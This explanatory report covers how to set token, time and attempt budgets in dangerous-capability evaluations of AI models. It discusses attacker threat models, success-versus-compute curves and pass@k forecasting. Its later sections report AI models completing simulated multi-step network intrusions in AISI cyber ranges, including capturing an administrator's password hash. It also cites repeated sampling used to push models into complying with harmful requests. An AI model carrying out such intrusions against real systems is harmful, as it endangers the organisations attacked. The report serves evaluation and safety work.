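An evaluator can set most of a test's limits from five facts about a threat: how much money the attacker has, how much time is available in total, how long each response can take, how many attempts the attacker can make before being detected, and whether the attacker can check the results.

An attacker's money limits the total compute they can use. For a criminal, the likely proceeds suggest a ceiling on spending, because a fraud that brings in $1,000 loses money if each success costs more than that. This ceiling doesn't apply to a state seeking intelligence.

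Total time limits how long a single run can be. Suppose an attacker has $10,000 and three days, output tokens cost $10 per million, and the model writes 100 tokens a second. If we ignore the cost of input and tools, the money would buy a billion tokens, but one copy of the model could write only about 26 million in three days. The attacker would have to run nearly 40 copies at once to spend all the money. An evaluator who allowed a single run of a billion tokens would be testing something this attacker could not do.

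The time allowed for each response limits how much the model can write before each action. At the same price and speed, a second of output costs only a tenth of a cent, so a bigger budget helps only if it buys faster service. Evaluators should therefore set this limit in seconds and use the fastest service the attacker could get.

The number of attempts an attacker can make before being detected determines which *k* to use in pass@k. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft voluntary guidelines, contrasts debugging an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) on a local target with using it against a closely monitored remote one. An attacker can retry many times on the local target, but the remote one may require high accuracy on every attempt. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of at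 least one success in 100 attempts but less than a 10% chance in two.

How much help the evaluator should give the model depends on whether the attacker can check results. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback made no significant difference on three of the other four benchmarks.

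Even the 9.3-point gain may overstate what an attacker who cannot check results would get, because the study counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. Success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Four threats compared

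The entries in this table are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Finding a software flaw offline | Planning a biological protocol | Live phone fraud | Intrusion against active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buys more searching | Goes mostly on laboratory work | Little needed per call | Buys preparation |
| Total time | Weeks or more | Months, mostly in the laboratory | Minutes per call | Hours to weeks |
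| Time per response | No practical limit | No practical limit | About a second | Depends on the defenders |
| Attempts before detection | Almost unlimited | Few laboratory trials | One per victim, many victims | Few |
| Checking results | Quick, by running the code | Slow, only in the laboratory | Partial, from the victim's reactions | Partial, from the network's responses |
| **Limits that bind** | Money and total time | Checking and laboratory time | Time per response | Attempts and the defenders' speed |

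For the software flaw, the attacker works on their own copy of the program, so nobody notices failed attempts. The test is therefore no less realistic if the evaluator pauses the clock, allows long runs and many attempts, and tells the model when it has succeeded. AISI's capture-the-flag tests come close to this, with up to 50 million tokens per run and a signal when the model has found the flag.

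A biological protocol is different because nobody can tell from the text alone whether it works. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 produced working viruses. A larger token budget would have supplied more candidates, but the researchers would still have had to choose which ones to test. An evaluator should give the model plenty of time to write but no feedback on whether it is right, and score only the one or two protocols it recommends. Scoring the best of a hundred would assume that the attacker can tell which one is best, and they may not be able to.

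If people carry out the protocol with the model's help, the time they have matters more than the number of tokens. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises giving participants as much time as the attacker would have, or narrowing the task if the study has to be shorter. It also recommends that laboratory studies allow time for several attempts, because participants typically improve a lot after their first failures.

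Phone fraud has two stages with different limits. The attacker can prepare for hours before the call, so an evaluator could test preparation with a large budget and a paused clock. The call itself needs to be tested with the clock running, which can make models do much worse. The model also cannot retry a reply that the victim has already heard. However, the attacker can call someone else, so the fraud may be profitable even if few calls succeed.

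An intrusion also combines private preparation with live action. An attacker may be able to rehearse against a copy of the target's software as often as they like, then get only a few tries at the real network. A matched test would allow unlimited practice, score only the first few live attempts, and let the defenders keep working while the model computes its next step. The time available for each step would depend on how quickly the defenders notice and react. A test with no defenders measures whether the model can find a route through the network, but not whether it can do so before they respond.

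### What the official guidance asks for

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for this kind of matching. Developers that sign the code agree to write scenarios for each serious risk they identify. Their evaluations must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario, as well as the model's expected use, including similar scaffolds and tools. The code lists adapting rate limits and test-time compute (inference compute) among the ways to do this.

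Matching the attacker is a minimum. The same appendix calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model, so a developer could not use a poorly equipped attacker to justify careless testing. The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation. But the appendix does not specify a number of tokens, dollars or seconds, or whether evaluations should be timed at all, so a developer has to work these out from its own scenarios.

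The code says evaluators should have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, which is much longer than the few days some testers got in 2026. It also says independent evaluators should get adequate time and resources.

The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

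Some developers were already adapting their limits to the type of test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic used flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it reported results over five attempts for some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons tests.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft recommends writing "threat profiles" that identify the attacker, the steps towards the harm, and where the model would help. If an attacker could put more effort or money into getting results from a model than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for the gap when interpreting the evaluation. For tests of safeguards, the draft suggests compensating for this gap by giving testers more access or splitting a complex task into parts.

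### Why the low end of the range matters too

Testing only at the highest budget doesn't show how many people could use an ability. Suppose two models can both complete an attack for $50,000, but only the second can also do it for $5. They look equally dangerous at the high budget, although far more people could afford to misuse the second. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at high inference budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while results at low budgets show how accessible the ability is.

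Low costs can also change which attacks are worth attempting. A human expert would not spend a day breaking into a small business to gain $200, but an attacker might try it if a model could do the work for $5. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests using economic models of cybercrime to look for targets like this. It also gives an example in which a model takes over work that occupies 20% of an attacker's time. The attacker could in theory carry out 25% more attacks, because each now takes 80% as long.

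### Attackers' budgets are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows what attackers can spend or how many attempts they will get. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a response to an earlier version of the U.S. guidelines, warned that applying them involves significant uncertainty because AI systems and the threats they pose are poorly understood. The U.S. AI Safety Institute itself lists imitating attackers among the main problems in managing misuse, since a developer may be unable to reproduce their time, resources or specialist knowledge. Token prices are also falling, so a token budget based on even a good estimate of an attacker's money soon becomes too small.

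Some of the five quantities are more uncertain than others, though. The pause people tolerate on the phone depends on human conversation and is unlikely to change much in a year, so a one-second limit can stay the same even as models become able to write more tokens in that second. Whether an attacker can check a result also depends mostly on the task. Estimates of money and detection are weaker, so evaluators should revisit them more often.

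Evaluators can also test how much a wrong guess would matter. If they estimate that an attacker has $10,000 and the model still fails at $100,000, the estimate could be ten times too low without changing the conclusion. But if the model succeeds at $12,000, the estimate is too uncertain to justify leaving out safeguards. Under the European Commission's code, developers are asked to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold, and a fall in the price of inference could be one of them.

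### A convenient threat model can excuse a weak test

A more serious problem is that developers benefit from choosing an attacker who will fail. A developer could assume a novice with $500 whose first mistake alerts the defenders, test the model under those limits, and conclude that it is safe. The same model might succeed for a criminal group with more money and a private copy of the target to practise on. Each of the five quantities requires judgement, so a developer has five opportunities to make the test easier to pass, whereas a common fixed budget at least applies to everyone.

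If a developer declares several scenarios, readers can see whether it left out an important attacker. For a cyber test, the scenarios might include a lone criminal, an organised group and a state, with at least one in which the attacker can practise without detection. CSIS likewise recommends that government bodies and independent experts develop tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Shared scenarios of this kind would leave developers with fewer choices.

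The developer should also publish its scenarios, limits and reasons before it has the results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends writing threat profiles before training a model, when the developer has little opportunity to tailor them to the model's weaknesses. The EU code requires the developer to send a report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market, but that report includes the evaluation results, so the developer can write its explanation after seeing them.

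Some scenarios may be too sensitive to publish in full. The U.S. guidelines suggest that developers can usually publish broad categories of attacker, but may need to restrict detailed biological scenarios to a small group. A developer could publish the budget, the response time and the number of attempts, and give the details of the attack to a regulator or an independent evaluator in advance. Outsiders would have to trust the regulator or evaluator to judge whether the limits fit the threat.

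### One model faces many threats

Matching every test to a threat could also require many tests. Four threats with three types of attacker each would need 12 sets of limits. According to the U.S. guidelines, even a single ability, such as finding software flaws automatically, may serve a criminal group and a state in different ways.

Many of these tests can share the same runs. If evaluators did not tell the model its budget, they can apply lower caps afterwards, and ten independent attempts also show how often the model would succeed if it had only one, two or five. But evaluators need separate runs to test the model without feedback, which they cannot remove from a finished run, and to find out how a victim or defender would react to a delay, which they cannot learn from a run with a paused clock.

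Evaluators can save the expensive tests for models that might pass them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. A model that cannot find its way through an undefended network with a large budget is unlikely to get through one where defenders are responding. Ruling out a model based on an easier test is less safe for fraud, because a model that writes a poor script might still do well by adapting to what the victim says.

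No list of scenarios will cover every use of a general-purpose model, so the European Commission's code also calls for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and abilities. An evaluator who matches most tests to known threats would still need to set aside some of the budget for this testing, and would have no particular attacker on which to base the time and compute limits.

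## The case for reporting a curve instead of a single score

Evaluators can avoid choosing one budget by setting a high limit, recording how much budget each run uses before it succeeds, and reporting the success rate at every budget up to that limit. Readers can then compare models at a particular budget, such as 2.5 million tokens, or look at the highest budgets if they are worried about a well-funded attacker.

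AISI argues that a model's capability is a curve over compute, and that a single score doesn't show how much compute the evaluator allowed. Brown, who works at OpenAI, similarly points out that longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of models all raise performance by using more inference. He wants developers to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

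In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), Tommaso Cerruti argues that a model that looks safe in a small test may be unsafe against a more persistent attacker, who can try many versions of a prompt, use another model to improve them, and spend the most effort where it seems to be working. He proposes that evaluators estimate risk at several levels of attacker effort and state the conditions under which each safety claim holds. For example, "Refused in all of 100 attempts per prompt" is narrower than "refuses harmful requests" but much easier to check.

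METR thinks a single score is fine when success barely changes with spending, as long as the budget is reasonable. But an evaluator has to try several budgets to find out whether this is true.

### How to draw the curve

McFadyen and colleagues build the curve from individual runs. Each run scores zero until the token count at which it first succeeds, and one from then on. The curve is the average of these scores:

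*success rate at t tokens = runs that have succeeded by t ÷ all runs*

Suppose an evaluator makes five runs. Four succeed, at 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The curve then shows a success rate of 20% at 2 million tokens, 60% at 20 million and 80% at 50 million. If a task gives partial credit, a run is counted as zero until it reaches its best score, and at that score from then on.

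A curve drawn this way can never fall. That suits a capture-the-flag task, where an attacker can stop after finding the flag. It is misleading for tasks where nobody can tell that the model has succeeded, because the model may go on to replace a good answer with a bad one.

The invented figures below show how much a single score can hide.

| Tokens per run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 10% |
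| 10 million | 25% | 30% |
| 25 million | 26% | 38% |
| 50 million | 26% | 44% |

An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would think A was the more capable model. At 50 million, B is well ahead and still improving. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is rising when the test ends:

*growth at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2*

Here *y* is the success rate in per cent. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling of the budget into a gain per tenfold increase. For model B, this gain is (44 − 38) ÷ 0.301, or about 20 percentage points. For model A, it is zero.

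McFadyen and colleagues describe growth below 1 point as weak. In a small test, a single run can move a model across that threshold. Their study used 12 problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, with five runs of each, so one success in the second half of the budget raises the curve by 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase in the budget. Evaluators should therefore report how many successes the growth figure is based on.

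### Why a rising curve gives only a lower bound

A run that reaches the cap without succeeding might have succeeded with another million tokens. Model B's 44% is therefore a lower bound on what it can do, and the growth of 20 points suggests that the true figure is higher.

A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, since turn caps and timeouts can also flatten it. If a model uses 64,000 tokens a turn, for example, a cap of 100 turns stops every run at 6.4 million tokens. A chart that continues to 50 million will show a flat line after 6.4 million, even though no run went past that point.

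McFadyen and colleagues also stopped a run when a second model judged that three or more consecutive answers were equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models got no feedback on their answers, this rule ended 92% of runs, and only 8% used their full 30 million tokens. The curve was nearly flat at high budgets largely because the models kept giving equivalent answers. A scaffold that prompted them to try something different might have produced further gains. Evaluators can help readers interpret a plateau by reporting how many runs succeeded, ran out of tokens, timed out or started repeating answers.

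A curve may rise because the model solves new tasks or because it solves the same tasks more often. AISI now reports these separately, as "reach" and "reliability". If a capability threshold depends on the hardest attack in a test, greater reliability on easier attacks may not bring the model closer to that threshold.

### Tokens, money or time on the horizontal axis

An evaluator has to choose what to plot success against, and the choice can change which model looks better. Suppose one model needs 2 million output tokens to solve half the tasks, at $5 per million and 200 tokens a second. Another needs 1 million, at $20 per million and 50 tokens a second. The second model uses half as many tokens, but it costs $20 instead of $10 and takes 5.6 hours instead of 2.8.

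Tokens are the easiest unit to reproduce, because testing software records them and they don't depend on prices. However, a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. A token count can also leave out other models that helped, as when McFadyen and colleagues excluded the tokens that judge models used.

A horizontal axis in dollars is easier to compare with an attacker's budget, and it can include costs other than inference. But a price cut moves the curve to the left even if the model hasn't changed, and a model that people run on their own hardware has no single price.

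Elapsed time matters most when an attacker faces a deadline or has to respond live. It depends on the hardware and how busy the servers are. It is also a poor measure of the total compute used by the teams of models that Brown has in mind, since ten copies can use ten times as many tokens in the same number of hours.

Tokens are probably the best default unit for the curve's compute axis when an attack has no tight deadline. Readers can roughly convert tokens into money or time if evaluators also publish the split between input and output tokens, the prices on the day of the test, the model's speed, and how many copies ran at once.

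### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think without its own model card. Deep Think is a mode that uses more compute before answering, and a model card is a developer's description of a model and often of its safety tests. The resulting dispute raises the question of whether a model needs a new safety assessment when its inference budget is much larger.

Deep Think should have its own tests if it counts as a new model. If it is Gemini 3 with a larger compute budget, the tests of Gemini 3 could cover it, but only if they used a comparable amount of compute. The label is less important under Brown's proposal, because a developer would test a model up to the budgets that users can realistically reach, whether through an official mode or their own scaffold.

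A curve would also help readers interpret Deep Think's benchmark results. McFadyen and colleagues' survey of published test conditions lists one submission per question on Humanity's Last Exam for Google's Deep Think announcement, but no limit on tokens, turns, time or cost. Without a budget, readers can't tell how much of the score came from the extra compute.

### Predicting long runs from short ones

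An evaluator who can't afford long runs can try to predict the results from short ones. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to the success rate against the logarithm of the token budget. Model B gains 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget, so the line predicts 50% at 100 million tokens and 70% at a billion. It also predicts an impossible 110% at 100 billion, so the actual success rate must fall below the line by then.

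Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, report that average success rates in recent evaluations follow a straight line of this kind, but that the curve for a single task is roughly S-shaped. It stays near zero, climbs steeply, and then levels off, because successful runs at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens.

According to AISI, the overall curve is smooth because each larger budget brings another group of tasks within reach. The trend will continue only if the test contains tasks that become solvable at the next budget, and short runs reveal little about those tasks. Suppose half of all runs solve a task within 5 million tokens. If the model were retrying until it got lucky, about 13% of runs would solve the task within 1 million. If nearly every success takes about 5 million tokens, almost no runs would solve it within 1 million,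 and a test capped there would show no sign of the ability.

Evaluators can use how long tasks take people to guess which ones lie just out of a model's reach. AISI found that when a task takes a skilled human ten times as long, a model needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The relationship varies a lot between tasks, though, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering.

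The evidence on how well these predictions work is mixed. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens per run. But they also found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model will be able to complete, and concluded that evaluators will have to keep increasing the compute they use. A low-compute test that shows a model is better than its predecessor may not show whether the model can carry out a particular attack.

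A straight line fitted to results at small budgets can also overestimate performance at larger ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured the quality of their solutions in Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten independent attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating one further attempt, so repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. When results were pooled across benchmarks, every system was gaining less than that by the largest budgets. The agents kept improving, but a line fitted before the slowdown would have overestimated their performance. Elo compares the quality of solutions, so success rates on pass-or-fail tasks may not slow at the same budget.

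Plateaus caused by the test conditions lead to the opposite mistake. If a timeout flattens the curve, a forecast fitted to the flat part will predict no further gains. An evaluator should remove such limits before fitting anything, or use only the part of the curve that they don't affect. AISI is working on ways to forecast performance at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets, but still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

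### Predicting many attempts from a few

Evaluators can also try to predict how often a model would succeed in a thousand attempts after seeing it make ten. For a single task this is simple if the attempts are independent. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

Across a set of tasks, how average pass@k rises with more attempts depends on how the tasks vary in difficulty. For example, a model might solve one task in half of its attempts and another in one attempt in a thousand. Its average pass@k across the two tasks would be 50% with ten attempts at each, 55% with a hundred and 82% with a thousand. An evaluator who made only ten attempts at each task would probably not see the second one solved, and might conclude that the model had levelled off at 50%.

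*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in real data on mathematics problems and on attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. For any one problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Average success across the whole set usually improves much more slowly, following a power law, because a few very hard cases need many more attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. It eventually complied with every harmful request in the set, so there was no group of very hard cases, and the attackers' success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

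A common forecasting method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method often predicted success rates above 100%. They instead assume that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each task. They also spend more attempts on the hardest tasks, which largely determine the results when the number of attempts is high. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts against records of 10,000 attempts per task, and their method's forecasts came closest to the true rates.

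The method assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. This excludes an attacker who learns from each failure, the kind Cerruti describes. Kazdan and colleagues also couldn't check success probabilities below about one in 10,000, and they note that AI companies need forecasts for far more attempts than the study tested.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) raises a more basic problem by proving that the pooled results of *n* attempts per task usually don't determine pass@k for any *k* above *n*, however many tasks there are. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each of a very large number of tasks and the model solves half. It may have a 50% chance on every task, in which case two attempts at each would solve 75%. Or it may always solve half the tasks and never the rest, in which case two attempts would still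 solve 50%. The evaluator can find out which is true by making a second attempt at each task, but not by adding more tasks.

They then measured how much this matters, using public records of 10,000 attempts by Llama 3 70B at each of 140 programming problems. By those records, the model would solve about 29% of the problems if it had 1,000 attempts at each. An evaluator who recorded only 16 attempts per problem could narrow that figure only to between 22% and 50%, even with unlimited problems of the same kind, and so could not tell whether the model would cross a capability threshold of 25%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrinks to almost exactly 29%.

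Their most dramatic result matters less for a threshold like this one. On a set of mathematics problems, estimating the failure rate after 1,000 attempts from only 16 attempts left it uncertain by a factor of more than 2,600. But the success rate was between 92% and nearly 100%, so the model would be far above the threshold either way.

Singh and Singh also checked forecasts that assume a beta distribution. On three of four problem sets, the forecast failure rate was 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range. On the fourth, it was less than 1/85 of the bottom of the range, because one very hard problem accounted for nearly all the failures. They recommend that evaluators report direct measurements separately from forecasts, along with the range of results consistent with the data. For a dangerous capability test, a forecast is probably most useful for deciding where to use more compute.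 If it puts a model anywhere near a threshold, the evaluator should run the larger test.

### Turning a curve into a decision

A curve alone doesn't show a developer when to add safeguards, which is one objection to reporting curves. The developer can address this by setting a capability threshold at a point on the curve, such as a 25% success rate on the attack tasks at 50 million tokens per run. It can also fix the success rate and measure the budget the model needs to reach it, which METR calls "expenditure at fixed score". For example, a developer might start checking customers' identities if a model reaches 25% for $10,000 a task, and hold the model back if it does so for $100.

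AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, would cross the 25% threshold at about 26 million if its success rate rises in a straight line on a logarithmic token scale. Someone still has to choose which budget counts, and the arguments about attackers' money and time still apply to that choice. But with a curve, a regulator who disagrees with the developer's choice can look up the result at another budget instead of asking for another test. The developer should name its chosen budget before testing, as it should when reporting a single score.

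The crossing point is also less certain than a smooth curve makes it look. All the points come from the same runs, so a few lucky early successes can push up the whole curve. Where the curve is shallow, a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the budget. If the hypothetical model's success rates are wrong by 5 percentage points, which is plausible with a few hundred runs, the crossing point could be anywhere from 14 million to 50 million tokens.

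The other objection is cost, since testers already face what Axios calls "soaring compute costs" and a curve needs runs at high budgets. However, one set of runs up to the token cap also supplies every point below it. McFadyen and colleagues ran 71 cyber challenges five times each. At AISI's average of $10 a run, a curve up to 50 million tokens would cost about $3,550 per model. Runs that succeed early can stop, so most of the extra money goes to tasks the model hasn't yet solved.

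This saving disappears if the evaluator tells the model its budget, because each point on the curve then needs its own runs. The evaluator may have the resources to test only three or four well-spaced budgets.

A curve is even harder to measure in tests with human participants. People learn as they go in a laboratory trial, so the evaluator can't give the same person a small budget and then a large one and treat the results as independent. Each budget would need its own group. With 153 people, a trial of five budgets would have about 30 in each group, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

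## How much dangerous capability larger token budgets reveal

If models stopped improving after a couple of million tokens, the choice of budget would hardly matter, because a low common cap would give nearly the same result as a test at an attacker's budget. Until late 2025, evaluators saw something close to this in hacking tests, and larger budgets mostly just raised the cost of testing. AISI explains that many models levelled off quickly because they struggled to keep track of their progress, recover from failures and plan over long tasks.

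In a March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular found that larger budgets improved the performance of both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Each organization used a selection of its private hacking tasks to compare models from before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's success rates kept rising by a similar amount with each doubling of the budget, and models solved some tasks that none had solved before.

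Models needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks. These tended to be among the harder tasks, so they matter a good deal if a capability threshold depends on the hardest attacks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens might have ranked the models correctly but still reported that they couldn't carry out these attacks.

Raising the cap alone would probably not have been enough, because the history of a long run outgrows the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. AISI therefore used compaction, in which the scaffold condenses the history so that the model can keep working, and Irregular did something similar. Without compaction, a run can fill the context window long before it reaches 50 million tokens, and the success curve would then flatten even if the model could have gone further.

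AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the models. But the newer models gained more with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that they were better at using long runs. AISI also cautions that it did enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

### Seven benchmarks with a similar set-up

The March study covered only hacking, and AISI noted that results from METR suggested the gains might not continue for all software engineering tasks. To compare several kinds of work, McFadyen and colleagues then ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also used earlier AISI data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and from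 five models on The Last Ones, bringing the total to 12 models.

Each model attempted each task in five independent runs. On the five non-cyber benchmarks, it made five more runs per task with feedback on its answers. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary the model wrote.

The table compares each model's performance at the budget typical of published evaluations with its performance at the study's much higher cap. Where published budgets vary, it uses the highest. The last column is calculated from the others by dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

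| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

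Scores on TerminalBench rose only 1.3 points, but its budget rose by little more than a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, nearly as much as on FrontierMath. This is a rough projection from a small budget increase, but all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the cap. On HealthBench, by contrast, multiplying the usual budget by more than 600 added almost nothing.

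Gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points, with a spread of plus or minus 11.0. With only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, that average amounts to solving one or two more problems. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was measured on 100 questions and was larger when models were told whether their answers were correct.

How much capability a token cap hides depends on how many tokens the tasks require. SWE-Bench Pro does not show that a modest cap is enough for software tasks, because 16 million tokens is the top of the range that published evaluations use, and the bottom is about 473,000. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator with a cap of 1 million tokens would therefore have missed a lot, while one with a cap of 16 million would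 have missed very little.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still gaining at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the cap of 50 million, though the remaining gain could be small for some. AISI adds that the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million tokens.

### Harder tasks, steadier success and fewer tokens

McFadyen and colleagues measure how much newer models have gained in reach and reliability. They add efficiency, or solving tasks with fewer tokens, as a third kind of progress.

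They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. If we ignore tasks that a model solved only once, the two combine simply:

*success rate = reach × reliability*

Suppose an older model can solve 10 of 20 attack tasks, each in 40% of runs, so its overall success rate is 20%. A newer model can solve 15 of the tasks, each in 80% of runs, so its rate is 60%. If the newer model solved those 15 tasks only as reliably as the older model, its rate would be 30%. If it kept its 80% reliability but could solve only 10 tasks, its rate would be 40%.

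Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this part of the study, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reach increased most on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks, where the gains were concentrated among the harder problems. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, including the capture-the-flag tasks, but not significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

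The efficiency comparison could have been unfair to newer models, because they solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the tasks that every model could solve, and found much the same pattern.

An old token cap holds back the newest models most, because much of the progress has come from reaching harder tasks. If newer models mainly did the same work with fewer tokens, the cap would become less restrictive every year.

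AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A new model with a higher average score may therefore fail at some attacks its predecessor could carry out, and a developer may need to test the most worrying tasks again.

### The effect on time horizons

AISI estimated that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models had an 80% chance of completing those of its capture-the-flag tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, this task length, called the time horizon, rose to about 14 hours. For one recent model, the same increase in budget raised the time horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

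In a test capped at 2.5 million tokens, these models would appear able to reliably complete tasks that take a skilled hacker a morning. With 20 times the budget, they can complete tasks that take nearly two working days. The extra tokens would cost an attacker very little, since AISI's runs at the higher cap averaged about $10.

Making the token budget 20 times as large extended the horizon about sevenfold at the frontier and sixfold for the other model. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold, since the tokens a task needs grow no faster than the time it takes a human. This suggests that models often fail longer tasks for other reasons too.

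The 14-hour estimate is probably less certain than the 2-hour one, because a horizon is harder to estimate when a model fails few of the tasks.

The cap also changes how fast models appear to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra budget. The starting figures below are invented but produce a difference of about that size.

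| | Best model a year ago | Best model now | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 4-fold |
| Horizon at 50 million tokens | 1.5 hours | 14 hours | 9-fold |

Fourfold growth in a year is two doublings, and ninefold growth is about 3.2 doublings, or 60% more. If the same difference applied to AISI's earlier estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months. AISI calculated the 4.7 months over a longer period, so the 2.9 months is only a rough estimate. But a government that used the slower trend to decide when to prepare for an attack of a given length could greatly overestimate how much time it has.

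### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag tasks are short compared with a real intrusion, in which an attacker has to get through a network one step at a time. AISI tests this ability in simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its 32-step range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route through it.

McFadyen and colleagues capped each run at 100 million tokens. AISI reports that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have found that no model could carry out the whole attack. The evaluator might still have had some warning, because AISI also records how many of the 32 steps a model completes.

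In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI tested two versions, and the later one completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Both versions can complete the attack, but with so few attempts, the difference between their success rates could easily be chance.

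Extra tokens helped some models more than others. Of the five models in McFadyen and colleagues' data, three were still making progress at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off early in the attack, and more tokens seemed unlikely to take it much further. Mythos Preview also levelled off, but after completing a high share of the steps on average.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help.

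In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models started on a computer on the network, with no login details for the company's systems. They had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the Windows machines in the research division. AISI gave them this goal but no instructions on how to reach it. The models formed theories about the defences, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools.

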